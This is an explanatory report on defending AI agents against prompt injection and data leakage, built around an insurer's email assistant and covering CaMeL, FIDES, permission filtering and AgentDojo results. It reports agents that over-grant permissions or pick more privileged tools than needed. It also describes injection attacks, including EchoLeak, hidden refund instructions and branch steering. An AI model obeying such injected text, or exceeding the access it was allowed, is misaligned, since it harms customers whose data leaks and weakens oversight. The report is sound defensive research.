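AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues staged, in three trials each, with a typical delay of half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough for a password or a customer's bank details. The system raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. In a separate simulation, AEGIS caught one of the four attacks only because it had a list of known injection phrases, which an attacker could reword.

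The system also depends on how precisely someone has described the assistant's job. At the insurer, a monitor like this could stop the assistant from opening the payroll files or contacting an unknown server. It would be less able to stop the £1,500 refund, because the assistant would send it to the payment system over a connection that its job requires.

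## Giving the model only the data the request allows

A monitor like AEGIS could keep the insurer's assistant out of the payroll files, but the assistant needs the claims database for its job, and that database holds the records an attacker would most like to steal. The insurer can limit the damage by deciding which records the working model receives for each email.

### The argument for minimal access

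The argument for giving a model as little data as possible has three premises:

1. The inference engine processes text that attackers can influence.
2. A model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Anything in the model's context can appear in its output.

If all three hold, an attacker who gets text into the context may be able to extract anything else in it, and no instruction to the model can rule this out. Software outside the model therefore has to decide which data the request may use before any data enters the context.

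Attackers can influence what the insurer's assistant reads, because anyone with a policy can email it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were building tools for prompt injection. The argument would not apply to an assistant that read only text written by trusted staff, but that assistant could not read web pages or attachments.

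Both theory and measurement support the claim that models mix up instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model can't keep the two separate, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix.

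*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured how far a small Llama model's internal representations of instructions differ from those of users' text. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell steadily towards the layers that determine the output. The model partly separates the two, but loses some of that separation by the time it generates text.

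That result covers only one model, and a distance between internal numbers does not measure how often attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and every model failed, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside test of such attacks. But the insurer would need a rate of zero to rely on the model alone, since an attacker can keep sending emails.

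An output filter that searches for known wording can miss a fact that the model states in other words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that removes any run of eight words matching a protected document. It reduced the copying of longer passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a Qwen model.

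Data can also leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

The argument justifies withholding records that the customer has no right to see. This does not protect records she is allowed to see, which hidden instructions could still send to a stranger. Such leaks need a different defence because they can happen even when every permission is correct.

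### Why the model should not apply the permissions itself

A designer could instead give the model all the records and a list of who may see what. *Permit* (2026) and similar work approach this through training or control of the model's internal processing. *Permit* warns that general safety training can make the model behave with the same caution towards all users, despite their different permissions.

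*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries under access rules for each role. It compared putting the rules in the prompt, adding a separate verification step, and fine-tuning. Verification made refusals more precise, and fine-tuning helped models apply the rules unaided. Under every approach, though, models that leaked less tended to refuse more questions they should have answered.

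Other attempts have similar limits. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to match the user's permissions. This reduced violations by up to 86.5%, so about one in seven remained even in the best case. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a language model to filter documents by role and was right 85% of the time, but Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter scored higher on the same task. They also cite a model that blocked English-language attempts to extract data but let through 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili.

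*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that these decisions should be deterministic and made outside the model. A language model can help people draft and review the policy, but ordinary software should enforce it, because a database that compares two customer numbers gives the same answer no matter how persuasive the email is.

This comparison depends on accurate data labels. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 defences for retrieval systems and describe some that became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. The insurer's claims probably have reliable customer numbers, but its scanned letters may not. A claim file may also contain notes about another driver who is also a customer.

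### One account for every customer

Many agents use a single service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose the insurer has 400,000 claims and the assistant's account can read them all. If a hijacked assistant requests a stranger's claim, it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The request identifies only the assistant, whose account is allowed to read the claim, so the database correctly approves it.

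Arceo and Narsing (2026) write in *Securing the Agent* that one flaw of current agent systems is that tools run with the agent's credentials instead of the user's. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, although it needs only those of the person asking. In another of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates also has permission to delete firewall logs, and it deletes them when somebody outside the IT team, who lacks that permission, asks it to.

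The remedy is to make every request carry the customer's identity as well as the assistant's:

allowed data = customer's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ data the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that a record must be in all three sets. If the customer may see three claims, the assistant may read claims but not payroll, and the customer's email is about one windscreen, only the claim for that windscreen is in all three.

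David C relays a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, a claims handler might ask the assistant to summarise a customer's email. The handler may be able to open 500 claims, but the customer can see only three. While the email is in its context, the assistant should have access to those three at most. If the handler wants a comparison with other claims, the assistant can make it in a separate request that leaves the email out.

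### One refund request, step by step

When the customer writes that the company charged her twice for the £150 excess, the insurer's software could handle her request like this:

1. **Identity.** The mail gateway confirms the sender's address and matches it to a customer number. An email does not carry a login, so the gateway has to vouch for the sender, or send her a link to sign in. If the address matches no customer, or more than one, the assistant gets no claim data.
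2. **Token exchange.** The assistant's software sends proof of the customer's identity and its own credential to an authorisation server. The server returns a token, a signed pass that the claims database can check. The token names the customer as the person concerned and the assistant as the program acting for her. It allows only the reading of her claims and expires after five minutes.
3. **Permission filter.** The claims database and the document index check the token and search only records that belong to her.
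4. **Field removal.** The software keeps the amount of the excess, the dates of the charges and any refunds. It drops her home address, bank details and date of birth. The payment system already has her bank details, so the model only needs to give it the claim number.
5. **Assembly.** The software builds the context from the insurer's instructions, the email and the remaining fields.
6. **Deletion.** After the reply has gone, the software discards the token, the context and any temporary copies of the claim.

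The exchange in the second step follows OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard from 2020. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. The insurer should avoid that option because its logs would not show whether she acted herself or the assistant acted in her name.

A short expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful, but the database should still check each request. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent can therefore use account functions that should have required a new authorization decision. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

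For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) divides the permission check into three: whether the user may ask about this person or item, whether the user's role may use this source, and which fields the software should hide. These checks should come before the query runs and before the software offers a choice between possible matches. If the assistant asks whether the user means Anna Smith's claim or Alan Smith's, it has already disclosed that both claims exist.

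The filter also has to run where an attacker cannot bypass it. Arceo and Narsing ran the agent's control program both on the user's machine and on the server, and the filter stopped every leak in both places. But a tampered program on the user's machine could call an unfiltered search. Running the program on the server added about three seconds per request, which would hardly matter for email.

### Memory and deletion

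Deleting the context does not remove everything the assistant has derived from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information in such systems, including inferred, generated and remembered. According to the paper, traditional data rules cover only information an organisation has collected. If the assistant saves a summary of the customer's claim for next time, the summary needs a permission label too.

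Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, sets out rules for such labels. Each remembered item has an audience A, the people who were present when the assistant learned it. If V is everybody who will see the current conversation, the item may enter the context only if

V ⊆ A

which means that every current viewer belongs to the item's audience. A summary of several items gets the intersection of their audiences, so it can never reach somebody who could not have seen all its sources. When the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public items.

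Suppose a married couple share a car policy, and the wife asks the assistant privately about removing her husband. She is the only audience for that conversation. If both later join a call about renewal, the assistant's software leaves the private conversation out of the model's context. In a test with 10,000 artificial conversation histories, Liu found no forbidden item in any of 200,000 contexts. A search that ignored the audience put forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. The guarantee holds only if the software identifies people correctly, so a forged sender address would defeat it.

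A document index stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and deleting the passage may only mark the embedding as unused. Liu and colleagues describe work in which attackers with access to the index could partly reconstruct deleted text until the index was rebuilt. Changing the encryption keys at intervals reduced the overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 0.207 to zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. The low starting figure suggests the attack recovered only fragments.

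### Filtering before the search or after it

Search engines rank passages by relevance, regardless of who is allowed to see them. When a customer asks a question, another customer's letter about a double charge may match it better than her own claim does. The software can either apply her permissions during the search, so that it ranks only passages she is allowed to see, or search everything and remove forbidden results afterwards.

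Suppose the insurer's index has 100,000 passages. Twenty are about this customer, and five of those answer her question. Another 2,000 passages from other people's windscreen claims match the question equally well. The search returns the 50 best matches.

If the software filters after the search, the search picks 50 results from her five relevant passages and 2,000 others. Each passage has a 50 in 2,005 chance of being picked, so the expected recall (the share of relevant passages found) is about 2.5%. In about 88% of searches, none of the five is picked and the filter removes all 50 results. If the software filters first, it ranks only her 20 passages and finds all five relevant ones.

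Arceo and Narsing measured the same effect with a database that could filter only after searching. With 100 passages in the index, recall among the top five results was 1.000. It fell to 0.100 with 1,000 passages and to 0.002 with 50,000, even though the search fetched five times as many results as it needed. They recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search.

Both kinds of filtering prevented leaks in the tests. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of one department's searches for another's documents returned something forbidden, and with a filter none did. Of 90 queries containing prompt injections, 62% to 80% retrieved forbidden data without a filter and none did with one, because the filter does not depend on the query's text. The tests used 300 invented documents from three departments with tidy labels, so they show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often real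 labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues seem to report the opposite, citing a study in which filtering after the search exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries. The two results probably count different things. Liu and colleagues say the study argues that permission checks must come before any learned component, and many systems use a second model to re-rank the results before the filter runs. If an outside company operates that second model, the company receives other customers' letters even when the working model never does.

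Retrieval systems often check permissions after the search. *RAG Authorization*, a guide in the documentation for the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes two ways to do this. The software can check each result separately, or it can get a list of every document the user may read and keep only the results on that list. When the list is short, as it is for one customer, the insurer can instead give it to the search engine before the search. For a claims handler with access to thousands of files, filtering by a label such as the handler's team would be more practical.

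Filtering takes little time. Arceo and Narsing measured about 19 milliseconds in total, mostly spent confirming the user's identity, while the model took at least 450 milliseconds to answer. Filtering first can even be faster. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested searches over 50,000 documents and found that one database with built-in filtering answered searches limited to one customer organisation 74% faster than the usual combination of separate systems. It also ended leaks between organisations. Some of that speedup must come from consulting fewer systems rather than from filtering.

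Searches of very large indexes are usually approximate and work by moving from one passage to similar ones. Liu cites research showing that a strict filter can make this method miss results. With only 20 permitted passages, the insurer can avoid the problem by comparing the question with all of them.

### Removing names and details from text

Sensitive details are harder to remove from text than from a database, where you can drop a column, because a single sentence in a letter may contain a name, a diagnosis and a bank account. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes software that finds such details in retrieved documents and, before the model reads the documents, removes those the user isn't allowed to see. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for doing this earlier, before the documents are indexed, because an outside company may run the index as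 well.

Removing names often fails to hide who a document is about. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, that somebody can match the remaining details against another dataset. A rare car, a village and the date of an accident may be enough to identify a driver. The software can also replace each name with a consistent substitute, such as "Driver A", and keep the real names in a separate table, which needs its own protection. This preserves the relationships that the model needs, and the insurer's mail software can put the real name back into the finished reply.

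Anonymisation has had mixed results. In one system that Liu and colleagues cite, it left a leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on emails from the energy company Enron. The insurer should therefore redact documents the customer is allowed to see, but not rely on redaction to make forbidden documents safe.

### How many permissions agents hold

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French government agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, recommends limiting these systems' access rights as needed. In practice, excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

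*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) included actions their tasks did not require. This is far below the figure for GitHub workflows, but the two studies measure different things. A workflow can hold a permission for years without using it, whereas *SkillScope* looked for unnecessary actions.

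Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents several tools that could each complete the task, with different levels of privilege. Across 544 scenarios, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Some agents also switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. Extra training made these choices much less common. The tools were simulated, and real tasks seldom offer such a clear choice between privilege levels.

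*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found a similar tendency in agents that operate mobile phones. When an app displayed an ordinary permission request, the agents granted too much access so they could continue the task, even with no attacker involved. An agent should therefore not decide what it may access.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, the assistant could confirm a double charge from the claims ledger or from the bank's payment records, and neither source contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this kind of choice in about 30% to 33% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, calendars and files, and in 3.2% of tasks using Google's equivalent. Ranking permissions by level did not resolve these choices, because Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one permission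 that opens 11 functions and another that opens 355. The insurer has to decide which source would do less harm if it leaked, which a program cannot determine by counting permissions.

### Data that a model learned in training

A permission filter has no effect on what a model has already learned. If the insurer trains its working model on old claims, the details become part of the weights, and every customer's request uses the same weights. Arceo and Narsing exclude this case from their guarantee, because a model may repeat something from its training regardless of what the search returns.

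Oualha reports that language models can memorise training text word for word, especially text that occurs often. Models also tend to memorise rare cases, so a customer with an unusual illness or accident may be more exposed than most. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult because the weights combine information from the whole training set. The sure method is to delete the data and retrain the model, which can take months if the model is large.

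The insurer could train a separate model for each group of users with the same permissions. Arceo and Narsing accept that this would fully isolate what each model learned, but consider it impractical at scale. The number of groups can also grow quickly, since ten permissions that a user may or may not have allow up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

Adapters, the small sets of added weights that methods such as LoRA produce, would take fewer resources, and the engine could use the user's token to choose which one to load. This would keep each group's data separate only if the shared base model had been trained on no restricted data and each adapter on only one group's data. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* instead used adapters to teach one model the permission rules, so we can't judge from its disappointing results how well separate adapters would work. The adapter files would also be sensitive,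 since Liu and colleagues describe attempts to reconstruct documents from an adapter's weights.

A related design, SISA, divides the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Oualha explains that it is meant to reduce the computation needed to delete a record, because only the models trained on that record need retraining. The insurer could adapt SISA by counting only the votes of models trained on data the user may see. But each model would be trained on less data, and a user with few permissions would get an answer from few models.

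For most purposes, the insurer can take the simpler option of training the model on general insurance rules and invented claims. Real claims stay in the database, where the insurer can check permission for each request and delete a record when a customer asks.

### Whether less data makes the answers worse

Whether a model gives worse answers with less information depends on what the software removes. Other people's records are mostly a distraction, and removing them can help. In Liu's test, filtering by audience found as much of the permitted evidence as other methods that enforced the same rules. Compared with a search that ignored permissions, it raised recall among the top five results by 0.30, and the advantage grew as the researcher added more similar facts about other people. The unfiltered system also answered with a fact about the wrong person seven times, while the filtered systems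 never did, but seven cases were too few to confirm a difference.

Arceo and Narsing found that filtering raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 20% to 43%. They deliberately made the departments' documents very similar, so the gain would be smaller where documents have little in common. Both studies mainly measured what the search found rather than the quality of the final answers, but a model is more likely to answer correctly when it receives the right claim instead of five claims from other people.

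Removing parts of the relevant documents can make the model's answers worse. In one system that Liu and colleagues cite, discarding passages that were too easy to copy reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.39 to 0.13. In another, anonymisation reduced recall by up to 35%. The insurer should therefore strictly limit whose records enter the context, but be more cautious about removing fields from the customer's own records and test each removal on past requests.

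Some tasks need other people's data. To spot fraud, the insurer may want to know whether the same windscreen appears in several customers' claims. A trusted program can search all the claims and report to the model only that the photograph matches two earlier ones. If the model needs more, its software can request another field or record, and the policy decision point can treat this as a new request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes making more consequential increases in access harder to obtain. Releasing the date of an earlier payment might need only an automatic check, while a claims handler would have to approve the release of another customer's file.

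## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act

A permission filter decides which records may enter the model's context, but it does not control what the model does with them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data that it had permission to read. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

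*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot as the first known case of a prompt injection that could extract data from an AI product in commercial use. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer carried confidential details to an outside server without the employee having to click on anything.

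Copilot's permissions were all correct, and it could read only what the employee could read, which included both the email and the documents. The attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter on outgoing links and its list of approved web domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

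The same paper describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in a version of ChatGPT that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might have had no record of the leak.

Both attacks needed untrusted text, private data and an outward channel in the same context. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the Aim researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule would enforce this by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. But it would also stop Copilot from answering a question that needs both a supplier's email and an internal contract.

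### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to keep the ingredients apart. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does.

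The insurer's assistant has all three, since it reads customers' emails, looks up claims and pays refunds. Withholding the claims database would not be enough to comply, because the payment system is also sensitive. Accepting email only from trusted senders would defeat the purpose of the assistant. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the assistant draft replies and refunds for a claims handler to approve.

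An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it accesses internal systems.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on what an agent could do, but this also means it treats low-risk and high-risk actions alike. It requires supervision both for a £150 refund that the claims database supports and for a £1,500 refund copied from an email. Meta acknowledges that people may approve actions without checking them, and that the rule is poorly suited to background work where asking a person is disruptive. The rule also does not prevent lesser harms, such as false information in a reply.

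### Two models and a controller

A system can instead keep all three properties but divide them between models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes requests between them.

Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model never reads the email, so hidden instructions can't reach it.

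The one exception is when the quarantined model only sorts an email into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a word like "refund" cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also has a security gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the handler writes, "Send the repairer the photographs he asked for. His address is in his email." The privileged model plans the task correctly, and the quarantined model reads the email to find the address. Hidden instructions in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. Every step of the plan then runs as intended, but the photographs go to the attacker.

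### How CaMeL traces each value

Debenedetti and colleagues closed this gap with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the program, recording which values each new value came from and checking a policy before each tool call.

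CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is honest, so the insurer cannot let a customer's email play that role. The request should instead be the insurer's own standing instruction, for example to refund any overpaid excess and answer the customer. From that instruction, the privileged model could write this program:

```
customer = verified_sender(message_id)
email    = get_email(message_id)
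claim    = find_open_claim(customer)
extra    = claim.paid - claim.excess
if extra > 0:
    pay_refund(claim, amount=extra)
reply    = quarantined_model("Answer this email from the claim record",
                             email, claim)
send_email(to=customer.address, body=reply)
```

For the customer the company charged twice, `claim.paid` is £300 and `claim.excess` is £150, so the program refunds £150. The other customer paid his excess once, but his email contains instructions in white type to refund £1,500. His `extra` is zero, and the program never takes an amount from his email, so he gets no refund.

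The hidden instructions reach the quarantined model, which may follow them and write a strange reply. But that model cannot pay anybody, and the only private record it has received is the customer's own claim.

The interpreter's records matter when a plan is less careful. The insurer might set these two policies:

- `pay_refund` may run only if the amount comes entirely from trusted sources.
- `send_email` may run only if every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into the message.

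Suppose the privileged model had written a program that uses the quarantined model to extract the requested refund amount from the email and then pays that amount. Separating the two models would not prevent the £1,500 refund, because the program was written to pay the amount in the email. The interpreter would block the payment because the amount came from the email. Likewise, if the program had loaded other customers' claims to check for fraud and used them in the reply, the interpreter would block the reply. When a policy does not allow a call, the system can send it to a person for approval.

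Willison praises CaMeL for not using more AI to solve the problem, since a detector that catches 99% of attacks still misses 1%, and an attacker can look for those. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that designers should assume the model is unreliable and harden the whole system accordingly.

The design can also reduce how much data leaves the insurer. The privileged model needs to be capable because it writes the program, but it never receives the tools' results. So the insurer could rent a strong model for planning and run a small one on its own machines to read emails and claims.

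### FIDES and information-flow labels

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique in which software attaches labels to data and carries them along as it combines the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that puts two labels on everything an agent handles. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted. The confidentiality label records who may read it. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, then

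trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A summary of an email and a claim is untrusted because the email is untrusted. Only people allowed to read both the email and the claim can read the summary. Liu's rule for an assistant's memories limits readers in the same way.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and its details came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. A designer can require an action to satisfy both policies or just one of them. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to the commands agents type into a computer, explains that if satisfying either policy is enough, data can go to somebody who isn't on the list only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. For example, a claims handler could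 tell the assistant to send a file to an outside lawyer, but an email could not cause the assistant to do so.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES has its planning model choose one step at a time, and the model receives the result of each tool call before choosing the next. The software hides a result in a named variable only if reading it would make the planning model's context less trusted. The model might therefore see the date of an email but only a placeholder for its text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted data out of this context leaves the model more freedom to act later.

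Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text. It can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, and FIDES adds that form to the label. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text can carry anything. A policy can then let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action while still blocking free text. At the insurer, the planning model could receive a yes to whether an email complains of a double charge without reading the complaint.

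In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. One of its examples is an attack in which a stranger posts a request on a public project, and a coding assistant answers it with material from a private one. Labels mark the answer as coming from private data, so the software can refuse to post it publicly.

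### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. It also contains attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts everything into one context, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both.

| System | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
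|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The task figures come from runs without attacks, and the attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completes 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies completes 50%. The policies stop the attacks in both systems, and hiding the data lets FIDES regain a little of the lost task completion. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES did 16% better than the basic agent under the same policies, up from 8% with GPT-4o.

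These results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. If the insurer wrongly labelled the notes field in its claims database as trusted, an attacker who could write to it would get past the policies.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo and found that it blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 tasks and stopped nearly all the attacks.

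Much of the difference may come from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. When they turned the policies on, the completion rate fell from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points each way, but the drop appeared with both models.

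With the policies, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Without them, one attack in 240 succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four in 382 with MiMo-v2.5, so most of the protection came from separating the models. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use. If the user asks only for a list of recent payments, the plan has no step that sends money. The policies matter for the remaining third, where the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker wants.

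CaMeL may add less protection for newer models, some of which already resist most attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). The attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, also without CaMeL.

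Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models have made these designs unnecessary, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker adapts. In the public competition that He and Zharmagambetov reported, people found attacks that worked on every one of the 13 models. AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence for or against a current model's safety, and the better argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee does not depend on the wording of the attack.

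CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before the email is read. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program didn't include it. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the difference. At the insurer, a customer who asks about a double charge might also mention that the new windscreen leaks, and the refund program would have no step for arranging a repair.

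Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. It does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior a prompt injection relies on.

FIDES addresses this problem with restricted answers, which let the agent choose its next step from a short list. Another approach is to write every likely possibility into the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

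Stronger models seem to plan ahead better. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The researchers used no policies, so the whole loss came from planning in advance.

A planner can also follow the rules while defeating their purpose. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with one branch for each tool. The program could carry out whatever instruction the file contained, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. Garby and colleagues found that attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

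### False content in permitted data

A fixed plan limits which actions an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still influence which ones the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if a plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, a web page could display an advertisement that looks like one. The agent follows a branch that the planner wrote, clicks on the advertisement, and ends up on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried checking each click against the page's code or with a second model, but devised attacks against both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which limits the choices and details that untrusted data can affect but leaves the meaning of an action as an open problem.

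Labels cannot detect false information either. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, but an attacker has replaced the bill, so the agent follows the user's instructions and pays the wrong person. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's stated scope excludes this case, and that several independently built systems fail on much the same few cases. They consider this a limit of information-flow control in general.

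In a milder example from Costa and colleagues, an email causes the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They reply that a stricter policy could also require the content of a message to be trusted, but an assistant under that policy could never send a summary of an outsider's email. For the insurer, the separate checks on the refund have to deal with a customer who lies about why she deserves one.

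### Writing the policies

In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper says that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved", because users have to write and maintain security policies. Users who get too many approval requests also start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

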